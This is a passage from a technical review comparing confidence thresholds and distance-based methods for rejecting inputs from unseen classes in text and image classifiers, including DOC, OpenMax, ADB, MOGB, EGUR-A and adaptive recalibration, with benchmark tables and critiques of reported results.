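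In the 2022 run with 25% of StackOverflow classes seen, accuracy and rejection F1 together imply that the softmax cutoff rejected only about 6% of the unseen titles, whereas DOC rejected a little under half. The softmax cutoff was most lenient in this setting because only five classes were seen. Its rejection F1 on StackOverflow therefore rose as more classes were seen, although there were fewer unseen titles to find. Xu and colleagues write that every method's rejection F1 falls as more classes are seen, but in their own results the score for the softmax cutoff (listed as MSP) rises from 11.66 to 37.86.

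On Larson and colleagues' data, DOC kept a clear lead even with 75% of the intents seen. The out-of-scope requests in the test set help explain this by lowering the share of inputs from the 112 seen intents to 59%. On Banking and StackOverflow, where the classes are the same size, 75% of the test inputs come from seen classes in the 75% setting.

#### The reversal on StackOverflow

In the 2020 run with 75% of StackOverflow classes seen in training, DOC's rejection F1 was 16.8, half that of the softmax cutoff. The published accuracies imply that DOC rejected about a tenth of the titles from unseen classes, while the softmax cutoff rejected between a fifth and three tenths.

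DOC must have rejected so few unseen titles because their sigmoid scores were high. Its fitted thresholds cannot be the cause, since a flat 0.5 cutoff on the same scores would have rejected no more.

The reversal disappeared in 2022, when DOC's rejection F1 at that setting was 65.3. Zou and colleagues ran the same methods again in 2025, also on BERT and with TEXTOIR. They report macro-F1 over all classes, so the three runs compare as follows on StackOverflow:

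| Classes seen | Method | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | MSP, 0.5 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| 25% | OpenMax | 46.0 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| 25% | DOC | 47.7 | 57.3 | 45.8 |
| 50% | MSP, 0.5 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| 50% | OpenMax | 68.2 | 67.7 | 69.7 |
| 50% | DOC | 62.8 | 76.8 | 64.9 |
| 75% | MSP, 0.5 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 75% | OpenMax | 79.8 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| 75% | DOC | 75.1 | 84.4 | 78.1 |

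The two softmax methods gave nearly the same results each time, while DOC's varied by up to 14 points. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because DOC's macro-F1 with 25% of StackOverflow's classes seen had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across Zou and colleagues' five seeds, and the 2022 figure is more than 11 points higher. The 2022 and 2025 runs used the same multiplier of 3 and the same learning rate, and neither paper explains the difference. The training of the sigmoid network, or something in the code, seems to matter more than the choice of threshold rule.

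DOC beat the softmax cutoff in all nine of Zou and colleagues' settings. Its lead was 2 to 8 points on StackOverflow and 4 to 21 on the other two collections. OpenMax also beat the softmax cutoff in most settings. On StackOverflow, it beat DOC in 2025 with 50% and 75% of the classes seen, though DOC had been ahead in 2022.

With 75% of Larson and colleagues' intents seen, OpenMax scored about 10 points below the softmax cutoff in all three runs, with macro-F1 of 73.2, 71.2 and 74.6. At this setting, its standard deviation across Zou and colleagues' seeds was more than 6 points. All three runs used the default tail size of 20, a fifth of the 100 training examples per class in this dataset.

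#### More training data, worse rejection

Zhang and colleagues also trained every method on between 20% and 100% of the labelled examples. The softmax cutoff and DOC both became more accurate overall with fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on fewer examples gives lower scores, so more unseen inputs fall below the threshold, while more examples make the network overconfident in the seen classes.

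If they are right, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 partly measures how long the network trained and on how much data. DOC is partly protected in principle because its thresholds rise with the scores of a class's own examples, but it showed the same trend.

### Stricter thresholds and separate thresholds

All of these comparisons use 0.5 as the single cutoff. None includes a higher cutoff, or one that the developer chose from validation data. DOC's thresholds lie between 0.5 and 1, so they are stricter on average than the baseline's, and they also vary between classes. Either difference could explain the gain. The results with 25% of classes seen show that 0.5 is too low for that mix of inputs, and a flat cutoff of 0.8 might have produced as large a gain.

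A better control would set the single cutoff so that it falsely rejects the same share of held-out inputs from seen classes as the fitted thresholds do. Any remaining difference would come from treating the classes separately. Guarrera and colleagues' image tests come close to this, and their differences in false acceptance were mostly small and didn't consistently favor either method.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues shows how much strictness alone can affect the results. They accepted an input if its distance from the nearest class centre was within that class's radius. They set each radius to enclose a chosen share of the class's training examples, and varied only that share. The table gives macro-F1 on the 150 intents.

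| Training examples inside the radius | 25% of classes seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| 90% | 79.3 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| 95% | 82.2 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| 97.5% | 83.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| 98.75% | 82.5 | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| 100% | 80.1 | 86.6 | 89.3 |

With 25% of classes seen, the best radius left out 2.5% of the training examples. With 50% or 75% seen, the best radius left out none. Raising the share of training examples inside the radius from 95% to 100% gains 4.4 points when 75% of classes are seen and loses 2.2 points when 25% are. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between the softmax cutoff and DOC, so whether DOC beats the cutoff with a fixed multiplier of 3 can depend on the share of classes seen. Shu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues all kept the multiplier at 3.

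### What the test collections leave out

Across the tests, fitted thresholds generally beat a cutoff of 0.5 by a wide margin when most inputs are from unseen classes, and the margin shrinks as the share of seen classes grows. In the tests that keep the score fixed, the cutoff does better only when 75% of classes are seen: on the newsgroups, on the product categories with the pretrained encoder (in macro-F1 only), and on SwDA.

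In the collections with equal class sizes, at least a quarter of the test inputs come from unseen classes. A bank assistant that supports nine requests in ten is outside that range. If the trend continues, the flat cutoff would do better there, but probably only the tests on SwDA and ATIS have so few unseen inputs. Their results conflict, and the fitted thresholds do better on ATIS even when 75% of its classes are seen.

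The nine collections are all text, and the unseen inputs almost always come from the same source as the seen ones. A hidden newsgroup, for example, shares the seen newsgroups' style of writing and often their jargon. The test may therefore be harder than real use, where some unseen inputs are plainly off topic, or it may be easier, if Larson and colleagues are right to object that hidden classes are distinct from the seen ones. Only their collection contains requests that people wrote specifically to be out of scope.

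Few groups have run these tests. DOC's developers ran the two tests on sigmoid networks. The SofterMax group at Tsinghua University ran the softmax test and the first two on BERT, and wrote the software Zou and colleagues used for the third.

Later papers often copy baseline results instead of running the baselines themselves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they took their MSP, DOC and OpenMax figures from the 2020 paper. One of their OpenMax entries for StackOverflow has the F1 values of a different method. They also credit their SNIPS figures to the 2020 paper, which did not test SNIPS. Xu and colleagues' 2026 results for the three baselines match the 2022 figures to the second decimal place. Their own method uses newer and smaller encoders and a different split of the data, so its lead over DOC combines the effects of several changes.

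### No rerun on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a flat softmax cutoff with fitted thresholds on an encoder newer than BERT, or on the output probabilities of a large language model. The results from 2017 to 2022 come from networks that are now several generations old. The product tests suggest that a better encoder shrinks the benefit of fitting, while the tests with more labelled data suggest that better-trained networks can be more overconfident. It is unclear which effect would be larger in a current model.

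Zou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open language model, without either threshold rule. They gave it the list of seen Banking intents and asked it to name one or answer that the request was unknown. With 25% of the intents seen, the model got 23.6% of requests right. Fine-tuning it on the seen intents raised that to 26.0%, still well below the 40.4% of BERT with a softmax cutoff of 0.5. With 75% seen, the fine-tuned model reached 70.0%, compared with 74.2% for BERT with the same cutoff. Zou and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the fine-tuning data, which contained no requests whose correct answer was "unknown".

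## Unseen inputs that no confidence threshold rejects

A single cutoff and a set of per-class thresholds both reject inputs with low scores. If the network gives an overdraft request the same label and score as a balance enquiry, any threshold on that score accepts both or rejects both.

### Overlapping scores

Suppose that, among inputs given the same predicted label, the scores of seen inputs follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of unseen inputs follow a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a lower mean. The table gives the false acceptance rate for three distances between the means, at thresholds that reject 5%, 20% and 40% of the seen inputs.

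| Distance between means | AUROC | 5% false rejection | 20% false rejection | 40% false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 44% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 80% | 60% |

In the first row, a good threshold solves most of the problem. In the last row, the two error rates always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Per-class thresholds let a developer be strict on a label with a lot of overlap and lenient on one with little. They can't move a label to a better row, because that takes a different score or network.

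Results on brain recordings of epileptic seizures come close to the last row of the table. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) treated four common seizure types as seen and four rare ones as unseen, and in each round also hid one of the common types from training. The best of seven scores reached an AUROC of 0.66 on the rare types, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.6 in the table. With a cutoff on that score that accepted 10% of the rare-type recordings, the network accepted and correctly labelled only 26% of the seen-type ones. On the hidden common types, in patients the network had not trained on, all seven scores had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58.

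Two of the common types are "non-specific" labels, which doctors use when nothing points to a more specific type, so some overlap between types is inherent in the labels. The classifier was also only moderately accurate (55% to 74% on the seen types), and a better one might separate the scores further.

### High confidence on near-known unknowns

A *near-known unknown* is an unseen-class input that closely resembles a seen class, such as a bird that looks like a nighthawk but belongs to a species absent from the training data. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measures how often rejection methods accept the most misleading of these. It takes the unseen inputs to which the classifier gives a softmax confidence of at least 0.9 and computes the share that each method accepts, called the high-confidence false known acceptance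 rate (HC-FKAR). These errors matter most where a person reviews only the uncertain cases.

HC-FKAR is partly circular for MSP cutoffs because any cutoff at or below 0.9, such as 0.5, accepts all of these inputs and so scores 100% by definition. The MSP figures under 100% reported below come from cutoffs above 0.9.

Chen and colleagues used three image collections:

- CUB, with 100 seen and 100 unseen bird species
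- FGVC-Aircraft, with 50 seen and 50 unseen aircraft variants
- ImageNet-hard, with 500 seen classes and 49,000 images from unseen classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's own

The classifier is a linear softmax layer trained on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that was left unchanged. The next table lists the false rejection rate and then HC-FKAR for each method at its default threshold. Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. The ViM score accounts for how far an input's features lie outside the subspace that the training features mostly occupy.

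| Method | CUB | FGVC-Aircraft | ImageNet-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 23.8% / 44.2% | 47.5% / 86.9% | 26.3% / 76.3% |
| Energy | 14.5% / 62.2% | 22.1% / 98.2% | 16.4% / 57.7% |
| ViM | 39.1% / 25.8% | 83.7% / 2.9% | 13.0% / 52.5% |

On the aircraft, the MSP cutoff rejected nearly half of the genuine images and still accepted 87% of the confidently misread ones. ViM avoided these errors only by rejecting five in six genuine images.

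A stronger encoder did not remove the problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet50, an older network, with DINOv2 on the aircraft images, the share of seen images that the MSP system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 0.101 to 0.495, but HC-FKAR also rose, from 0.484 to 0.869. The comparison used default cutoffs, not matched false rejection rates, and the ResNet50 system may have been rejecting almost everything, since it accepted and correctly labelled only a tenth of seen images. Part of the rise may therefore come from the DINOv2 system accepting more images of every kind.

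#### Evidence from the predicted class

Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, checks whether an input lies among the training examples of its predicted class:

1. The classifier proposes its top class, c.
2. The system measures the distance d from the input's features to the nearest training examples of c, and computes the class's *support* as 1 − d / τ_c, or 0 if that is negative. The support threshold τ_c is specific to the class.
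3. It computes three more values between 0 and 1. They measure how much closer the examples of c are than those of the nearest other class, how many of the input's nearest neighbours belong to c, and how much closer the centre of c is than the next centre.
4. It takes the lowest of the four values, so a strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. One minus this value is the local risk.
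5. It averages the local risk with a residual risk, which is similar to ViM's measure, using a weight chosen from seen data.
6. It rejects the input if the combined risk exceeds a cutoff, also chosen from seen data.

Suppose the bank's lost-card reports are much alike and have a support threshold of 2, while its balance enquiries vary widely and have a threshold of 6. A request at a distance of 3 has no support if the predicted class is lost-card report, and a support of 0.5 if it is balance enquiry.

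EGUR-A's last step is one cutoff on a class-dependent score, as with GHOST, although Chen and colleagues present the method as addressing a different question from thresholding a score. Unlike an MSP cutoff, EGUR-A uses information about how far an input lies from a class's examples, which the softmax output doesn't show.

For a fair comparison, every other method uses a cutoff that gives the same false rejection rate as EGUR-A. In each cell, the first figure is the false acceptance rate over all unseen inputs and the second is HC-FKAR.

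| Collection | False rejection | MSP | Top logit | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 41.1% | 9.7% / 26.1% | 13.7% / 33.1% | 12.9% / 24.6% | 11.6% / 19.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 69.8% | 11.6% / 32.6% | 18.3% / 47.2% | 7.8% / 9.7% | 8.8% / 7.1% |
| ImageNet-hard | 23.8% | 24.1% / 84.7% | 13.9% / 44.7% | 11.6% / 36.0% | 12.7% / 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest high-confidence unseen images on all three collections, though its lead over ViM was small on two of them. Its overall false acceptance rate was higher than plain MSP's on the birds and ViM's on the other two collections. The false rejection rates are also very high, and few services could reject 70% of the inputs they were built for.

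Class-specific thresholds seem to matter. On the aircraft, the four checks without the residual risk gave an HC-FKAR of 24.1%. Sharing calibration across all classes raised it to 57.7%, while the false rejection rate fell only from 69.8% to 64.7%.

Choosing the weight in step 5 from seen data alone put too much weight on the local checks, so Chen and colleagues added a fixed correction. They justify it with results on unseen aircraft, so those test inputs had some influence on the rule. But the corrected rule also picked the best of the weights they tried on a fourth collection, of cars, which they had not used to design it.

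### A learned boundary around each class

Zhang and colleagues also judge an input by its distance from a class, but they learn the allowed distance by gradient descent. Their method, ADB (adaptive decision boundary), encloses each seen class in a ball in feature space. Each ball is bounded in every direction, so ADB reduces the open space risk that remains with a threshold on a logit or softmax value.

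ADB starts from a BERT network trained with an ordinary softmax loss. The centroid of class k is the average feature vector of its training examples. The radius Δ_k is the only other quantity the method has to learn, and it minimizes

average of |distance of example i from its own centroid − Δ_k|

Examples outside the ball increase its radius, which lowers false rejections, while examples inside it reduce the radius, which makes the ball less likely to contain unseen inputs. The system rejects an input that lies outside every ball and otherwise assigns it to the class with the nearest centroid. As in DOC, the input may fall outside the boundary of the class it is assigned to.

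The loss weights the two errors equally. The average absolute difference between the radius and the examples' distances is smallest when the radius equals the median distance, so a fully trained radius leaves about half of the class's training examples outside. If five balance enquiries lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, the differences add up to 11 at a radius of 3, 13 at a radius of 5 and 25 at a radius of 9.

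Real systems can't have rejected that many inputs. With a recall of 50% on every seen class, F1 on those classes could not exceed 66.7%, but ADB scored between 70.9% and 88.6%. Early stopping could explain the difference. So could dropout, which would make distances larger in training than at test time. In either case, the useful radius depends on training details as well as the loss.

ADB beat DOC by a wide margin when few classes were seen. These are macro-F1 figures in percent, with both methods on BERT:

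| Collection | DOC, 25% seen | ADB, 25% seen | DOC, 75% seen | ADB, 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 58.0 | 71.6 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| 150 intents | 66.4 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 88.5 |
| StackOverflow | 47.7 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 86.0 |

ADB's lead of 33 points over DOC on StackOverflow is probably too large, because DOC scored almost 10 points higher there when the same group reran it in 2022. ADB also differs from DOC in its training loss, score and thresholds, so we can't tell from the table how much the learned radius contributes.

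#### Several boundaries per class

A single ball suits a class whose examples form one compact group. But balance enquiries might form two groups, one about current accounts and one about savings. A ball around both also covers the space between them, where overdraft requests might fall. Li and colleagues point out that no radius removes this risk. They cite an earlier test in which only 57% of the intents in a large dialogue dataset had features consistent with a Gaussian.

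MOGB covers each class with several smaller balls. It starts with one ball around all training examples and splits any ball in which fewer than 90% of the examples share a label, unless the ball is already small. To split a ball, it picks one random example from each class present, forms a new ball around each, and assigns the remaining examples to the nearest one. MOGB repeats this clustering during training, while the loss draws each example towards the nearest centre of its own class. At the end it keeps only the balls that are pure and large enough, and sets each radius to the average distance of the ball's examples from its centre.

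With 25% of classes seen, MOGB's accuracy exceeded ADB's by 4.8 points on StackOverflow, 9.4 on SNIPS and 4.2 on Banking. With 75% seen, the gains were 1.0 to 1.6 points. Li and colleagues report that MOGB's seen-class F1 on StackOverflow was 87.8 in the 25% setting, but their macro-F1 implies 82.4, which reduces MOGB's gain over ADB in seen-class F1 from 9.0 points to 3.6.

The extra boundaries did not help much on their own. In the 25% setting, Li and colleagues tested them on features from ordinary training, without the new loss:

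| Accuracy | StackOverflow | SNIPS | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, ordinary training | 86.3 | 60.3 | 78.8 |
| Several balls, ordinary training | 85.7 | 62.6 | 77.4 |
| One ball, new training | 82.4 | 62.6 | 81.1 |
| Several balls, new training | 91.5 | 68.0 | 83.1 |

With ordinary training, using several balls did slightly worse than using one on two of the three datasets. The developer also has to choose a minimum ball size. On Banking with half the classes seen in training, varying this minimum changed the number of balls from 314 to 43, and the best result came with 104.

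ADB, MOGB and EGUR-A all assume that unseen inputs lie outside the regions that seen examples occupy in feature space. The network was trained only to tell seen classes apart, so it may map overdraft requests and balance enquiries to the same place. No boundary can then separate them, and Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Better classifiers with a simple logit cutoff

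If the features are the obstacle, improving the classifier might help more than changing the rejection rule. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a plain softmax network and two versions of a specialised method on the standard image benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the seen classes and AUROC for detecting unseen ones. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the seen ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

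They then improved only the training, using more epochs, stronger image augmentation and slightly softened labels. On TinyImageNet, with 20 seen and 180 unseen classes, the MSP's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, and using the top logit instead gave 83.0%. The same training also improved the strongest specialised method, but its average difference from the top logit across six benchmarks was only 0.03 points. Much of the reported progress in specialised methods may therefore have come from better training.

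Unseen classes similar to the seen ones were still harder to detect. Vaze and colleagues chose easy and hard unseen classes by their distance from the seen ones in ImageNet's category tree, and AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. They concluded cautiously that they had "insufficient evidence to reject" the idea in their subtitle, that a good closed-set classifier is all one needs.

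Newer results on bird species fit the correlation. Bahavan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with four methods that shape the feature space. The table compares their top-logit results, before their own modification, with those of Vaze and colleagues on the hard unseen species.

| Training | Accuracy on seen species | AUROC on hard unseen species |
|---|---|---|
| SupCON | 71.7% | 68.7% |
| SpHOR-Lite | 74.2% | 69.4% |
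| ConOSR | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| SpHOR | 77.1% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary softmax, Vaze and colleagues | 86.2% | 79.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, although the last row also differs in its pretraining. On the hard species, the MSP, the top logit and PostMax were within 1.4 points of one another for each of Bahavan and colleagues' four networks, so the network mattered more than the choice among these scores. The top logit beat the MSP on easy unseen species but lost to it on hard ones every time, which weakens the case for using the logit on the hard inputs this section covers.

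Chen and colleagues' aircraft results are a weaker counterexample than they seem. One of their baselines rejected 5.8% of the seen aircraft and labelled 72.2% correctly, so the classifier's accuracy without rejection was at most 78.0%. Bahavan and colleagues' networks, trained on the aircraft themselves, reached 81% to 86%. The top logit had an AUROC of only 0.565 on the DINOv2 features, against 0.907 on easy and 0.823 on hard unseen aircraft for Vaze and colleagues' ResNet-50. DINOv2 is a stronger general encoder, but adding a linear layer to it did not produce a good aircraft classifier, so the results don't meet Vaze and colleagues' condition.

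ImageNet-hard is better evidence against confidence thresholds. The top logit had an AUROC of 0.90 on it, but a cutoff that rejected 24% of seen images still accepted 45% of the high-confidence unseen ones. Average performance over all unseen inputs can be good even when a cutoff fails on the few that most resemble a seen class. Improving the classifier is still the sensible first step because it helps with both classification and rejection, but an accurate classifier needs a separate test on unseen inputs that resemble seen classes.

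### Thresholds recalibrated in use

Several groups in 2026 proposed adjusting thresholds while a system is running, when unseen inputs start to arrive. In *PACO*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for systems that must also sort unseen images into new classes as they arrive. They set the starting thresholds on practice tasks built only from seen classes, then update them using new classes once they contain enough images. They report large gains from improving the thresholds without changing the features.

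However, adjustment without labels can go wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that store the test inputs they score as least like the seen classes and compare later inputs with them. During a stretch with no inputs from unseen classes, such a detector stores unusual inputs from seen classes. Similar inputs then score as more likely to be unseen, so it stores more of them. When at most 10% of inputs came from unseen classes and these arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored examples ended up being from seen classes, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

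A threshold set on training data to reject 10% of seen inputs, and left unchanged, rejected 19.4% of them in the test. Balachandran's remedy recalculates the threshold from the unlabelled inputs. If the target is 10% and at most 20% of the inputs are unseen, the system rejects the lowest-scoring 8% of all inputs. Even if all of these were seen, they would make up at most 10% of the seen inputs. With a further allowance for sampling error, the method rejected 4.2% of seen inputs on average and typically caught 67% as many unseen inputs as a threshold set with labels.

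Some of that loss is unavoidable. If low-scoring requests become more common at the bank, customers may be phrasing balance enquiries differently or asking about overdrafts, and the unlabelled scores can be identical in both cases. Let α be the permitted false rejection rate and π the share of inputs from unseen classes, and suppose these inputs look exactly like the most unusual fraction α of inputs from seen classes.

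- A rule that rejects a share t of the unseen inputs also rejects αt of the seen ones.
- It therefore rejects πt + (1 − π)αt of all inputs.
- If the inputs were in fact all seen, this would be the false rejection rate, so it must not exceed α.

This gives

t ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 10%, a rule can reject at most 69% of unseen inputs when they make up 5% of all inputs, and at most 36% when they make up 20%.

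Labels remove the ambiguity, and a system may need only a few of them. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a medical image classifier that sends 5% of its cases to a doctor. As cases arrive, the system keeps re-estimating the score threshold that best divides them into a low and a high group, and it sends the doctor cases just above that threshold. It stores the features of the reviewed cases, then raises the scores of new inputs that resemble confirmed seen cases and lowers the scores of those that resemble confirmed unseen ones.

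With 95% of seen images accepted, the average false acceptance rate across four image collections fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. Most of the improvement came from one collection of tissue images, where the rate fell from 51.3% to 22.4%. On another collection, it barely changed (78.1% to 77.2%). Choosing the cases at random gave an average of 62.5%, so having the labels mattered more than which cases the doctor saw.
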